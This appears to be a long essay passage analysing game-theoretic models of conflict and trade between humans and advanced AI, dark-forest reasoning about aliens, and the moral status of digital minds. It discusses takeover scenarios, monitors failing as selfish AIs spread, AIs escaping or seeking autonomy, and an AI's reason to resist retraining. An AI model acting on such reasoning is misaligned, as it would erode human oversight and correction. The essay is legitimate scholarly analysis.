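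More trade also lets each side tolerate more suspicion. Trading is the better choice if the probability of the other side attacking is below (*t* − 2,000)/(*t* − 1,000). That limit is about 9% when *t* is 2,100, 50% when *t* is 3,000, and 90% when *t* is 11,000.

Salib and Goldstein use slightly different figures. Each exchange in their model is worth 3 to each side, and they leave out the 3,000 that peace was worth without trade. Trade alone must therefore be worth more than the 5,000 gained by attacking, which takes 1,667 exchanges. If both sides also kept the original 3,000, 667 exchanges would be enough. They accept that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but think rational players would settle on trade because it is eventually worth so much more.

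Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the traders are patient. If each side values the next exchange at *γ* times the present one, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − *γ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *γ* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a side could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one exchange a year the limit would be about 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow over time, which would allow less patient sides to prefer trade too.

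The series must also have no known end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, neither would lose any future trade by attacking after it, and each would have a reason to strike first. An AI that could foresee when it would no longer need humans would be in a similar position.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today in places where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but both studies involved only humans, and in both, neither group was about to become able to do everything the other could.

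### Could rights make an AI too strong?

An AI with money could buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer this worry by dividing AIs according to their power. Humans can control the weakest AIs whether or not those AIs have rights. The strongest would have nothing to fear from war and nothing to gain from trade, so giving them rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." Rights matter for AIs between these extremes. In the model, such an AI would attack immediately if it had no rights, so the worst that rights can do is delay the war.

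A later war could be much worse, though, if the AI used the time to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. They take no firm view on voting, and point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where they have no political rights. Owning property would also make it possible to fine AIs, and Salib and Goldstein would fine any that secretly upgraded themselves, even if the upgrade had not yet harmed anyone.

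Salib and Goldstein would rather grant these rights too early than too late. Paying an AI while humans can still take everything it produces is expensive, so it is a more convincing sign of good intentions than a promise. One objection is that people might find it hard to take the rights back. They reply that humans would probably unite to do so if AIs did something terrifying. That may reassure humans, but it also gives AIs a reason to doubt that their rights will last.

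*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own, with no possibility of anyone taking them away, its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. The paper predicts that superintelligent AIs would remain loyal to this arrangement, partly because many different systems would keep each other in check. But the case for peace through trade depends on AIs wanting what humans sell, and an AI that owns its computing resources has one less thing to buy from humans.

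### Better at everything, but still willing to trade

An AI could be better than humans at every task, including diagnosing patients and repairing servers, and still gain by trading with them. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task.

| | Diagnoses in an hour | Or repairs in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 10 |
| **Human** | 1 | 1 |

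In the time each takes to repair a server, the AI could make 10 diagnoses and the human only one. If the AI trades 5 diagnoses for a repair, both gain. The human gets 5 diagnoses for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI spends three minutes on the diagnoses instead of six on the repair.

However, the AI will never pay more for a repair than six minutes of its own time is worth. A busy surgeon's time is valuable because she can't be in two operating theatres at once, but an AI can run another copy of itself. If six minutes of an extra copy costs 10 cents in chips and electricity, the human can earn at most 10 cents an hour. Both sides still gain from the trade, but the human can't live on that wage. Mohseni cites economic research that likewise finds that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

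Humans would do better if the AI were short of something they don't need. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may pay people well to look after its servers, because using chips to control repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. Humans don't need chips to live, and the AI could pay them in energy or medicine. If it is short of energy, feeding humans uses up energy it could use to find primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They also suggest that a more powerful AI might build fusion reactors and end the shortage.

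Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee safety, because it only makes trading better than not trading when both sides keep what they own. Suppose a worker does 8 repairs a day, and solar panels on the land that grows his food could power enough AI to do 50. The AI gains by hiring him if the land is off limits, but it gains more by taking the land if it can do so easily.

Something like this happened to horses. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but few people would pay to feed them. Unlike horses, humans own property, and they own nearly all of it. Whether that would protect them depends on whether their property rights survive.

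### When exchange stops being enough

Even a peaceful bargain may leave humans worse off than they were before AI. When Ana bought a deeper pump, Ben's share of the well halved without a fight. Mohseni builds a model to find out when humans would be at least as well off as if AI had never existed. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

- *θ*, the AI's independence, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help.
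- *κ*, its capability, is how much of its goal it can achieve with each unit of resources.
- *x*ₕ is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI.
- *α*, its degree of care, is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 for an AI that doesn't care to 1 for an AI that cares about nothing else.

If humans get a share *x* of resources, their welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are when humans hold them. Before AI, humans held all resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans can reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources.

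Consider an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. If it gives them a share *x* in return for their help, it can produce *κ*(1 − *x*). Alone, with all the resources, it can produce *κθ*. It gains from the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, and humans gain only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ. The share must also be large enough to keep human workers and institutions running. Mohseni calls this minimum *x̄*. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

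*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

If humans need a tenth of the resources, and that is enough to keep them working, trade can succeed until the AI is 90% independent. At 95%, the AI would give up at most a twentieth of the resources, half of what humans need. The AI's capability doesn't change this threshold, because an AI that is ten times as capable gains ten times as much from human help but can also produce ten times as much alone.

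The AI may not offer humans a good deal even when one exists. Suppose humans need only a twentieth of the resources to keep the power stations running, and would lose half their former welfare if talks broke down. An AI that could dictate terms would offer them a twentieth, and they would accept. With resources ten times as productive, their welfare would be about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. The result is the same even if the AI can produce nothing without humans.

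Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal good for both sides existed in 62% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI led to such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

Humans could also get a larger share by threatening to do damage. A fully independent AI might leave them a tenth of the resources if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. If the AI then became ten times as productive and humans could do no more damage than before, the threat would secure only a tenth of that share. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI won a war. That threat would work only as long as the AI still depended on that production.

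Some very unequal partnerships in biology last. Most complex cells, including ours, depend on mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. Mohseni argues that unequal partnerships last if the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. Humans might survive under an arrangement like the cattle's, but that isn't the kind of partnership with AI that people hope for.

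### How much would an independent AI have to care?

When an AI no longer needs humans and has nothing to fear from them, only care can give it a reason to leave them enough. Giving humans the share *x*ₕ costs it *κx*ₕ of its own goal, to which it gives a weight of 1 − *α*. In return, human welfare is 0.632 instead of zero, and the AI gives this a weight of *α*. The gift is worthwhile only if 0.632*α* is at least (1 − *α*)*κx*ₕ. Rearranging gives the bound that Mohseni derives:

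*α* ≥ *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + 0.632).

The table shows the result both if humans always need a tenth of the resources and if the share they need shrinks as fast as capability grows.

| Capability | Minimum care if humans need a tenth | Minimum care if they need 1/*κ* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These are lower bounds. If the AI can dictate terms, the figures in the middle column rise to about 0.73, 0.96 and 0.996. Such an AI gives humans more resources only while the next bit is worth more to it in their hands than in its own. Each extra bit helps humans less than the one before, so the AI may stop giving before they have enough.

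Whether the middle or right-hand column is more realistic depends partly on technology. Better farming and medicine would let humans live well on less, but Mohseni thinks their need for land, food and energy can fall only so far. The answer also depends on whether the AI has an insatiable goal, one for which more resources are always valuable. If its goal is easy to satisfy, the amount of care it needs doesn't approach 1.

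Mohseni stresses that the numbers also depend on the chosen units. If we measure the AI's output in units ten times as large, a capability of 100 becomes 10, and the minimum falls from 0.94 to 0.61 without any change in the AI. So 0.94 doesn't mean that an AI must be 94% benevolent.

Without units, the condition is that the AI must value humans' former standard of living at least *x*ₕ times as much as everything it could achieve with all the resources. If humans need a tenth of the resources, their standard of living must be worth at least a tenth as much to the AI as its whole project. If they need only the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is one part in two billion of the Sun's output, the required fraction is only one in two billion. Mohseni's high figures are therefore compatible with the idea that traces of kindness might save us. But the same kindness protects humans less as the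 AI's own project becomes more valuable to it.

### Would an AI that doesn't need us leave us alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) is more hopeful about giving AIs independence. He expects some misaligned AIs to seek autonomy, either by escaping or asking for it. He thinks tighter control would increase the danger, and that AIs would have less reason to deceive people if they could legally pursue their goals in the open.

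Mohseni also credits Barnett with the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. The argument has some merit. A factory owner who depends on his workers may send thugs to break a strike, but he no longer has that reason to hurt them once the factory is fully automated.

Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, the partnership would end but humans would be as well off as before. However, an AI can harm humans without attacking them. If it wants the land, energy and materials that humans use, and can pay more for them, it may leave humans poorer through ordinary purchases, even if it doesn't need humans for anything.

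People may want to keep the power to correct an AI as well as a comfortable life. Suppose the AI can dictate terms, and no amount of comfort would make up for losing all control. Mohseni finds that the AI's degree of care must then be at least *ρg*/(*ρg* + *c*). Here *ρ* is the probability that humans with full control would correct the AI, *g* is how far the AI achieves its own goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* is the weight humans put on control. If *g* is 1 and *c* is one half, a 50% chance of correction requires care of 0.5, and a 90% chance requires about 0.64. Better oversight requires a more caring AI because the AI gives up more by accepting it. This applies even if the AI's goal is easy to satisfy.

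Barnett's argument is a good reply to the claim that an independent AI would attack humans simply because it could. But the argument from indifference does not depend on the AI needing humans, and independence would not stop it from wanting their resources.

### Who would protect the weaker side?

If wages fell to almost nothing, people might still live on what they own. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks humans could live on retirement income from their property, and that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values. A person with shares in a chip factory would be much better off than a horse, which owns nothing. But the shares would be worth something only if the AI respected the person's ownership.

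David Hume doubted that rules of property would hold between such unequal parties. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but that, strictly speaking, we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property against our will. He compared this to our relation to animals. He also wrote that their great superiority over American Indians had tempted Europeans to abandon all restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

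Hume may have been wrong about what the strong owe the weak, but legal rights still need an enforcer. Courts can protect a baby's inheritance because other adults are willing to enforce the law against a thief. If AIs became much stronger than all humans together, the law would need a different enforcer. Mohseni argues that it would have to be either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

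Having many AIs might help, as *Against Coercion* suggests, but in Mohseni's model, competition between AIs for human help can raise humans' share only to 1 − *θ*, which falls to zero as AIs become independent. Generous AIs may also lose ground to selfish ones. Suppose some AIs give humans a tenth of their resources, others give nothing, and all of them grow in proportion to what they keep. The selfish AIs will spread unless penalties take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If being caught means losing half its resources, monitors must catch at least one in five selfish AIs to prevent this.

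If the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, they become less reliable as selfish AIs spread. Suppose they would catch 40% of selfish AIs if all the monitors were honest. Once more than half the population is selfish, they catch less than 20%, and the selfish AIs take over.

Only a few people may hold the human power over AI, too. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of humans control the chips and other supplies that an AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stay better off than before AI until it is about 92% independent. Everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, and when the AI is only half independent, its degree of care must already be 0.81 for them to be better off than before AI. If it cares less than that, their welfare depends on how the 5% treat them.

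## Would a civilisation from another planet have reason to attack us?

An AI starts out needing humans for chips, electricity and repairs, which gives it some reason to trade. A civilisation on another planet has managed without us so far, and it would probably be stronger than us from the first moment of contact. Humans have had radio for little more than a century. Any civilisation we meet has probably had advanced technology for much longer, and one that could travel here would already have done something we can't. So the outcome would depend mainly on what the aliens wanted, as Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) argue in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*

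### How contact could help or harm us

Baum and colleagues describe many scenarios but don't estimate how likely any of them is. Even detecting a signal would tell us we aren't alone. Friendly aliens might teach us physics, help us end hunger and disease, or advise us on surviving dangerous technologies. Others might never affect us because they don't want to talk, or because they watch Earth from hiding as if it were a wildlife reserve.

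Aliens could also harm us without meaning to. They might bring a disease or an invasive species, or lose control of self-copying probes or their own AI. Even friendly contact could demoralise humanity, since small human societies have often collapsed after meeting more powerful ones.

Selfish aliens probably wouldn't come for food or slaves. Earth's organic molecules might not nourish them, and a civilisation that can cross interstellar space should have machines to do its work. Baum and colleagues see more danger in aliens that expand at the fastest rate they can sustain. Such aliens would want Earth's resources and might destroy humanity if it got in the way, much like the superintelligence in the argument from indifference.

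Aliens who gave everyone's interests equal weight might still destroy us on ethical grounds. If they valued lives, they might think that our resources could support more lives without us. If they valued ecosystems, they might want to save Earth's from us. And if they valued civilisations, they might want to protect the others. They would prefer us to change our ways, but if they doubted that we could, they would have a reason to strike early, because an expanding civilisation becomes harder to destroy. (The philosopher Bernard Williams also imagined benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without us.)

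Baum and colleagues point out that distant astronomers could detect the changes greenhouse gases are making to Earth's atmosphere, and they count this as one more reason to cut emissions. It seems a weak reason compared with the others. Aliens would have to infer from carbon dioxide that humans will one day threaten other stars, but a species that is damaging its only planet may look more likely to collapse than to expand.

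### The dark forest

Fear could lead aliens to attack even if they wanted nothing from us and had no opinion of our conduct. Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* compares the universe to a forest at night in which every civilisation is an armed hunter. The argument assumes that survival is a civilisation's primary need, and that civilisations keep expanding although the total amount of matter stays the same. Liu adds a "chain of suspicion", meaning that civilisations can't know each other's intentions, and a "technological explosion", meaning that a weak civilisation may become dangerous in less time than it takes to exchange messages. On these assumptions, the safest course is to hide and to destroy any civilisation you find.

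Suppose one civilisation has found another and can either strike from hiding or wait. Let *p* be the chance that the other would destroy it if it waited, and *L* the loss if that happened. A strike costs *C*, and there is a chance *e* that it exposes the attacker to some third civilisation, which then destroys it. If strikes always succeed, striking first pays when

*pL* > *C* + *eL*.

With a 10% chance of attack and a 20% chance of exposure, waiting has an expected loss of 0.1*L* and striking one of 0.2*L* + *C*. Striking is worse even if *C*, the resources used on the weapon, is zero. If the chance of attack is 20% and the chance of exposure is 10%, waiting loses 0.2*L* and striking 0.1*L* + *C*, so striking is better as long as *C* is less than a tenth of *L*. Since *L* is the loss of everything the civilisation has, *C* is probably that small for any weapon it could build.

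Even a civilisation that values survival above everything else may have reason not to strike, because striking could also get it destroyed. If the loss from destruction, *L*, is huge, the cost of the weapon is negligible, but the attacker still has to compare *p*, the chance of being attacked, with *e*, the chance that striking exposes it to destruction by a third party. Leaving out third parties therefore makes a big difference. Dam (2026) reports in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that in Kwan Hong Tan's model, which has only two civilisations, a civilisation should strike whenever *p* is at least the cost of striking divided by *L*. If a strike costs a thousandth of *L*, that threshold is 0.1%. A 20% chance of exposure would raise it to 20.1%.

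### Where the models disagree

A strike may also fail. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) argues that Liu's two axioms don't imply his conclusion, and builds a game in which each side's strikes succeed with probability *q*. If the other side strikes with probability *r*, a civilisation that waits dies with probability *rq*. A civilisation that strikes reveals itself if it misses, and dies if the return strike succeeds, so its probability of dying is (1 − *q*)*q*. If the weapon costs almost nothing, striking is safer only when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. A civilisation that faces a 20% chance of attack should then strike only if strikes succeed more than 80% of the time.

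The chain of suspicion resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose 10% of civilisations are hostile, and each of the others strikes with a probability equal to its current fear of being struck. Fear then climbs from 10% to 19%, then to 27%, and eventually to certainty. But Ou notes that this assumes some peaceful civilisations will strike when they are hardly afraid. If they all wait until the danger exceeds 1 − *q*, which is 20% when *q* is 80%, a 10% fear of attack doesn't lead any of them to strike. Restraint and mutual attack are then both equilibria, as in the assurance game.

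That result assumes the two civilisations are equals, which we and another civilisation probably wouldn't be. In one of Ou's simulations, civilisations grow at different rates and decide for themselves whether to strike. Those that weren't inherently hostile struck 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1% of their peers and none that were stronger. Attacking the weak had almost no downside, and the weak might not stay weak. When Ou removed sudden jumps in technology, the typical share of discoveries that ended in a strike fell from 36% to 18%. When a strike cost a hundred times as much, the share fell to 1%. The simulated universe is invented, but the results suggest that being weak would not protect us if others thought we might soon become strong.

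Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, also find a lot of fighting in their simulation. Selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe. Even civilisations that would rather not destroy anyone sometimes attack a growing neighbour because they don't know what it will want later. But the model assumes that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target. It also assumes that everyone knows where everyone else is, so an attacker doesn't have to worry about being seen by civilisations it doesn't know about.

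*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) builds several games from Liu's books. In one, as Dam describes it, many civilisations want a newly discovered planet destroyed, but each would prefer that another launched the strike. The attacker is anonymous in this game too. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of a strike and *v* is what the planet's destruction is worth to each civilisation. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, it approaches 90%.

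*MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) applies the lessons of the Cold War and concludes that even irrationally aggressive civilisations can probably be deterred. According to Dam, Korhonen multiplies four probabilities: that the attacker has identified its target, that it hits, that it destroys what it hits, and that no other civilisation responds. An attacker that is 95% sure of each has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of escaping punishment. The 19% risk of punishment would be enough to deter it in our example, where the chance of being attacked was 10%.

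Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that talking by radio would reduce suspicion between two civilisations, because people learn an unknown language by watching how its speakers use it, and radio signals give them nothing to watch. They fear that two civilisations unable to understand each other would attack out of caution. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reply that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more we haven't seen, and that something must be stopping them from attacking us. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack. But whatever has protected us so far may protect only civilisations that nobody has noticed yet.

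Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike or wait, and found that ten assume all the players are known. No real civilisation could be sure of that. In one of his examples, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will keep attacking it. Over three time steps, it can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But unknown civilisations might punish the strike, or might have destroyed the aggressor anyway. Dam calculates that the civilisation must put the chance of their getting involved at 44.5% or lower for striking to be the better choice whatever it believes they would do. With two hundred steps to come, the limit drops to 3.9%. Arguments for restraint are also weaker if they ignore unknown civilisations.

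Attacks tend to be most common in models where attacking takes few resources, works reliably or can be done anonymously. Nobody knows whether any of these would be true of real interstellar weapons, so we can't use the models to work out how dangerous the galaxy is.

### Should we send messages?

In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short description of Earth and humanity towards a star cluster thousands of light years away. The Nobel Prize-winning astronomer Martin Ryle opposed such efforts because he feared an attack. Baum and colleagues quote the geographer Jared Diamond, who thinks aliens might treat us as humans have treated unfamiliar peoples and apes, and calls astronomers who want to send signals "naïve, even dangerous". In 2010 Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning, comparing a visit from aliens to Columbus's arrival in America. David Brin,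 an astronomer and science fiction writer, objects that a few enthusiasts would be taking a risk on everyone's behalf, and wants a broad international discussion before anyone transmits.

Advocates of messaging, such as Douglas Vakoch of METI International, reply that any aliens able to reach us could probably already pick up our radio and television signals, which have been leaking into space for decades. The Russian radio scientist Alexander Zaitsev, who sent several messages, added that if every civilisation only listens, none will ever hear from another.

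A focused beam is much easier to detect than scattered television signals, so it could alert aliens who would otherwise have missed us. This weakens the argument that sending messages adds little danger because our signals already leak into space. If aliens already know about us, a message is less dangerous but also less necessary, unless they are waiting for a deliberate greeting before they reply.

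Ou finds a stronger case for hiding than for striking, since hiding makes sense even if most civilisations are peaceful and most strikes fail. The added risk from sending a message is the extra chance of detection multiplied by the extra chance of destruction once detected. If each is 1%, the message adds a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which is a lot to accept for a conversation. But Ou assumes that the benefits of contact are tiny compared with survival. If aliens might send advice that prevents a catastrophe, contact could also save us, and a one-in-5,000 chance of that would outweigh the danger.

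Nobody has data to estimate these chances. Jacob Haqq-Misra, one of Baum's co-authors, argues in The Planetary Society's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023) that we can't know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. This seems to support Brin's demand for wider discussion, because a sender can't show others that the risk is negligible and can't call a message back. As a cautious compromise, Baum and colleagues suggest that any first messages keep to simple mathematics and leave out human biology. Some earlier messages described the structure of DNA, which a hostile listener could use to design a biological weapon.

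### Aliens who don't hide

Some civilisations may be too powerful to need to hide. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. They use this idea to explain why humans seem to have appeared early, given that many stars will shine for trillions of years. On this account, loud aliens will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers, so a civilisation that sees no aliens has to appear before they arrive.

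We might not see an expanding civilisation coming until late. If it starts *D* light years away and expands at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, its first light reaches us after *D* years and its frontier after *D*/*v* years. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and travels at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. If it travelled at 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about 10 million years of warning. So if loud aliens travel very fast, most young civilisations would see an empty sky. Baum and colleagues instead conclude from the empty sky that rapid expansion is probably unsustainable.

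Hanson and colleagues estimate that we could meet loud aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Their model also implies that quiet civilisations are rare if loud ones develop from them. If one quiet civilisation in a thousand became loud, and each loud one ended up with a million galaxies, there would be about one quiet civilisation per thousand galaxies. Probably nobody would then be close enough to answer our messages or attack us soon.

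In the model, expanding civilisations stop when they meet. If our descendants had expanded too, contact would happen at a border between two powers, which might bargain over it. If our descendants had stayed at home, the other civilisation would reach them there, and they would depend on its goodwill.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion has to be visible. We see no signs of aliens in the sky, which is evidence against aliens that expand visibly, but machines could spread without our noticing. In that case some might already be nearby, and searching the Moon for alien artefacts would be a sensible precaution.

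### How aliens differ from AI

The aliens may be machines. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AGI, and that it would threaten our existence. But our position would still be very different from the one we are in with an AI built on Earth.

Distance weakens the threat of retaliation as a way to keep the peace. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side got 3,000 from peace, 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent and 1,000 if both attacked. Suppose the game repeats, each side survives an attack, and an attack ends the peace for good. By Ou's formula, restraint is then the better choice only if a side values the next round at least half as much as the present one, since (5,000 − 3,000)/(5,000 − 1,000) = 1/2. If a round takes as long as a signal and its reply, and a side discounts the future by 2% a year,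 the next round is worth half as much as the present one when it is about 35 years away. Peace would then be possible only with neighbours within about 17 light years. Humans and an AI can exchange messages in seconds, so they could build a record of kept promises much faster.

Distance protects us from aliens. They have the resources of their own planets and would need years to reach ours. An AI, by contrast, runs on computers that use our land and electricity, and it could attack without warning.

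Unlike aliens, AI systems exist because people choose to build them. People also decide how powerful to make an AI and what to connect it to, and they can test it before they release it. AI starts out weaker than us and may later overtake us, which gives humans a chance to prepare first, but also the motive for preventive war that Goldstein describes. If aliens were much older than us, that chance would have passed long before we met them.

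An AI trained on human writing also has no trouble understanding our messages, so the translation problem that worries Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis hardly arises. We can understand an AI's words without knowing whether it means them, and its knowledge of us would help it deceive us. But researchers can look for signs of deception by running the same AI thousands of times in different situations and examining its internal workings. We couldn't study an alien civilisation this way unless it sent us a copy of itself.

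Finally, developers can try to give an AI goals that include our survival, and retrain it if that fails. With aliens, we could at most influence what they think of us, by staying quiet or behaving well. Being able to retrain an AI is a large advantage, but it gives an AI that wants to keep its goals a reason to resist us that aliens wouldn't have.

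## Would superior minds matter more, and could that justify removing humans?

Aliens or AI systems with superior minds might have a better moral claim than we do to things we both need. They might gain more welfare than humans from the same resources, or they might have higher moral status, which could make it permissible to harm us for their sake. These are different advantages. A nurse may give the last dose of morphine to the patient in the most pain, because that patient will benefit most, without thinking that the patient has higher status than the others. Someone who would save a child before a dog, even if the dog had more to gain, thinks the child has higher status.

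*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare, and "super-patient" for one with superhuman moral status. A being could be one without being the other.

### The utility monster

Utilitarians traditionally hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, whoever receives it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this view by imagining a "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that we all be sacrificed "in the monster's maw", which Nozick thought unacceptable.

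No human gets a thousand times as much out of a sandwich as another. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds, if they have welfare at all, could be more like the utility monster, and they describe nine ways this might happen. One is that digital minds may need few resources to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one. The extra speed would take extra hardware, but a digital mind could keep gaining life by spending more money long after further spending had stopped extending a rich human's life.

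Its pleasures might be stronger too. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of having offspring, whereas no single meal improves its chances nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could design a mind without that imbalance, and without the boredom that makes the tenth chocolate worse than the first. If welfare consists in getting what one desires, they could also build a mind that wants only something very easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. (Some philosophers would say that satisfying such an odd desire does nothing for anyone's welfare.)

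Some of these methods would produce many beings that together outweigh a human, rather than one that does so alone. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse the two cases. The distinction makes no difference to a strict utilitarian, but someone who compares claims one at a time may think that a hungry human's need for food is stronger than a digital mind's need for slightly more electricity, however many digital minds there are.

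### What would it cost to keep something for humans?

Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources. Humans get 1 unit of welfare from each, and digital minds get 1,000.

| Share reserved for humans | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9,999,000 | 9,999,001 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Someone who cares only about the total will give humans nothing. Yet reserving 0.01% for them lowers the total by only 999, or just under 0.01%. Making the digital minds even more efficient hardly changes this. If they are *k* times as efficient as humans, and humans get a share *s*, the total falls by a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*), which is always less than *s*.

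0.01% of today's resources would be far too little to keep humanity alive, but Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds will make the world enormously richer. The world's resources would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% of them equalled all that humans have now. If they grew a million-fold, humans would have a hundred times as much as today. Shulman and Bostrom guess that, from an ordinary human point of view, this could be at least 90% as good as having everything.

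The compromise is attractive to anyone who isn't sure that maximising total welfare is right. Suppose we score each policy from 0 to 1, once by total welfare and once by how good it is for humans. Giving digital minds everything scores 1 and 0, while the compromise scores 0.9999 and 0.9. If we weight the two scores by how likely we think each standard is to be correct, the compromise has the higher average as long as our doubt about maximising total welfare is above about one in 9,000. This assumes that a point on one scale is worth as much as a point on the other, which a utilitarian might dispute.

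A mind with no such doubt would still take the last 0.01%, because leaving it to humans would deprive digital minds of 1,000 units of welfare for every 1 that humans gained. As in Yudkowsky's point about sunlight, the loss would still count even though it is small. This mind would have reason to keep humans only if they were useful.

Most people aren't strict utilitarians. Many think it's admirable but not required to give your possessions to whoever would benefit most, and wrong to take other people's possessions to do so. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that even ordinary principles of equality could leave humans with very little. Suppose a government pays everyone the same basic income, and 800 billion digital minds join 8 billion humans. If the budget stays the same, each payment falls to about 1% of what it was. That might be enough for a digital mind to live on, but not a human. Digital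 minds could also outvote humans if each had one vote.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025) finds a similar problem in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. It argues that the books' general principles could lead us to put human interests far below those of other beings, although Birch, Sebo and Keane recommend fairly modest changes.

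Rules about copying would help. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. Governments might also require anyone who copied themselves to share one vote with the copies. Such rules would not discriminate against digital minds, since we would accept them for humans. Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing digital minds that want to protect humans' share, but they worry about engineering someone's consent in advance, which many people would object to if parents did it to a child.

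### Is there a status above ours?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher status than a person. On the view he favours, persons are beings that can reason about what to do and answer to each other for their actions. He treats personhood as a threshold, like a voting age. A 70-year-old is much further past 18 than a 19-year-old, but each has one vote. Similarly, some people reason much better than others, but we don't think they matter more. Buchanan argues that a far more intelligent being would be an enhanced person with the same status as the rest of us.

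Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that the equality of humans may not extend beyond the human range. He uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds for moral status. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant ability raises a being's status, while above a weak one, very large improvements might, though moderate ones don't. A language school, for example, may put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Similarly, all humans might have the same status, while beings with far greater abilities have a higher one.

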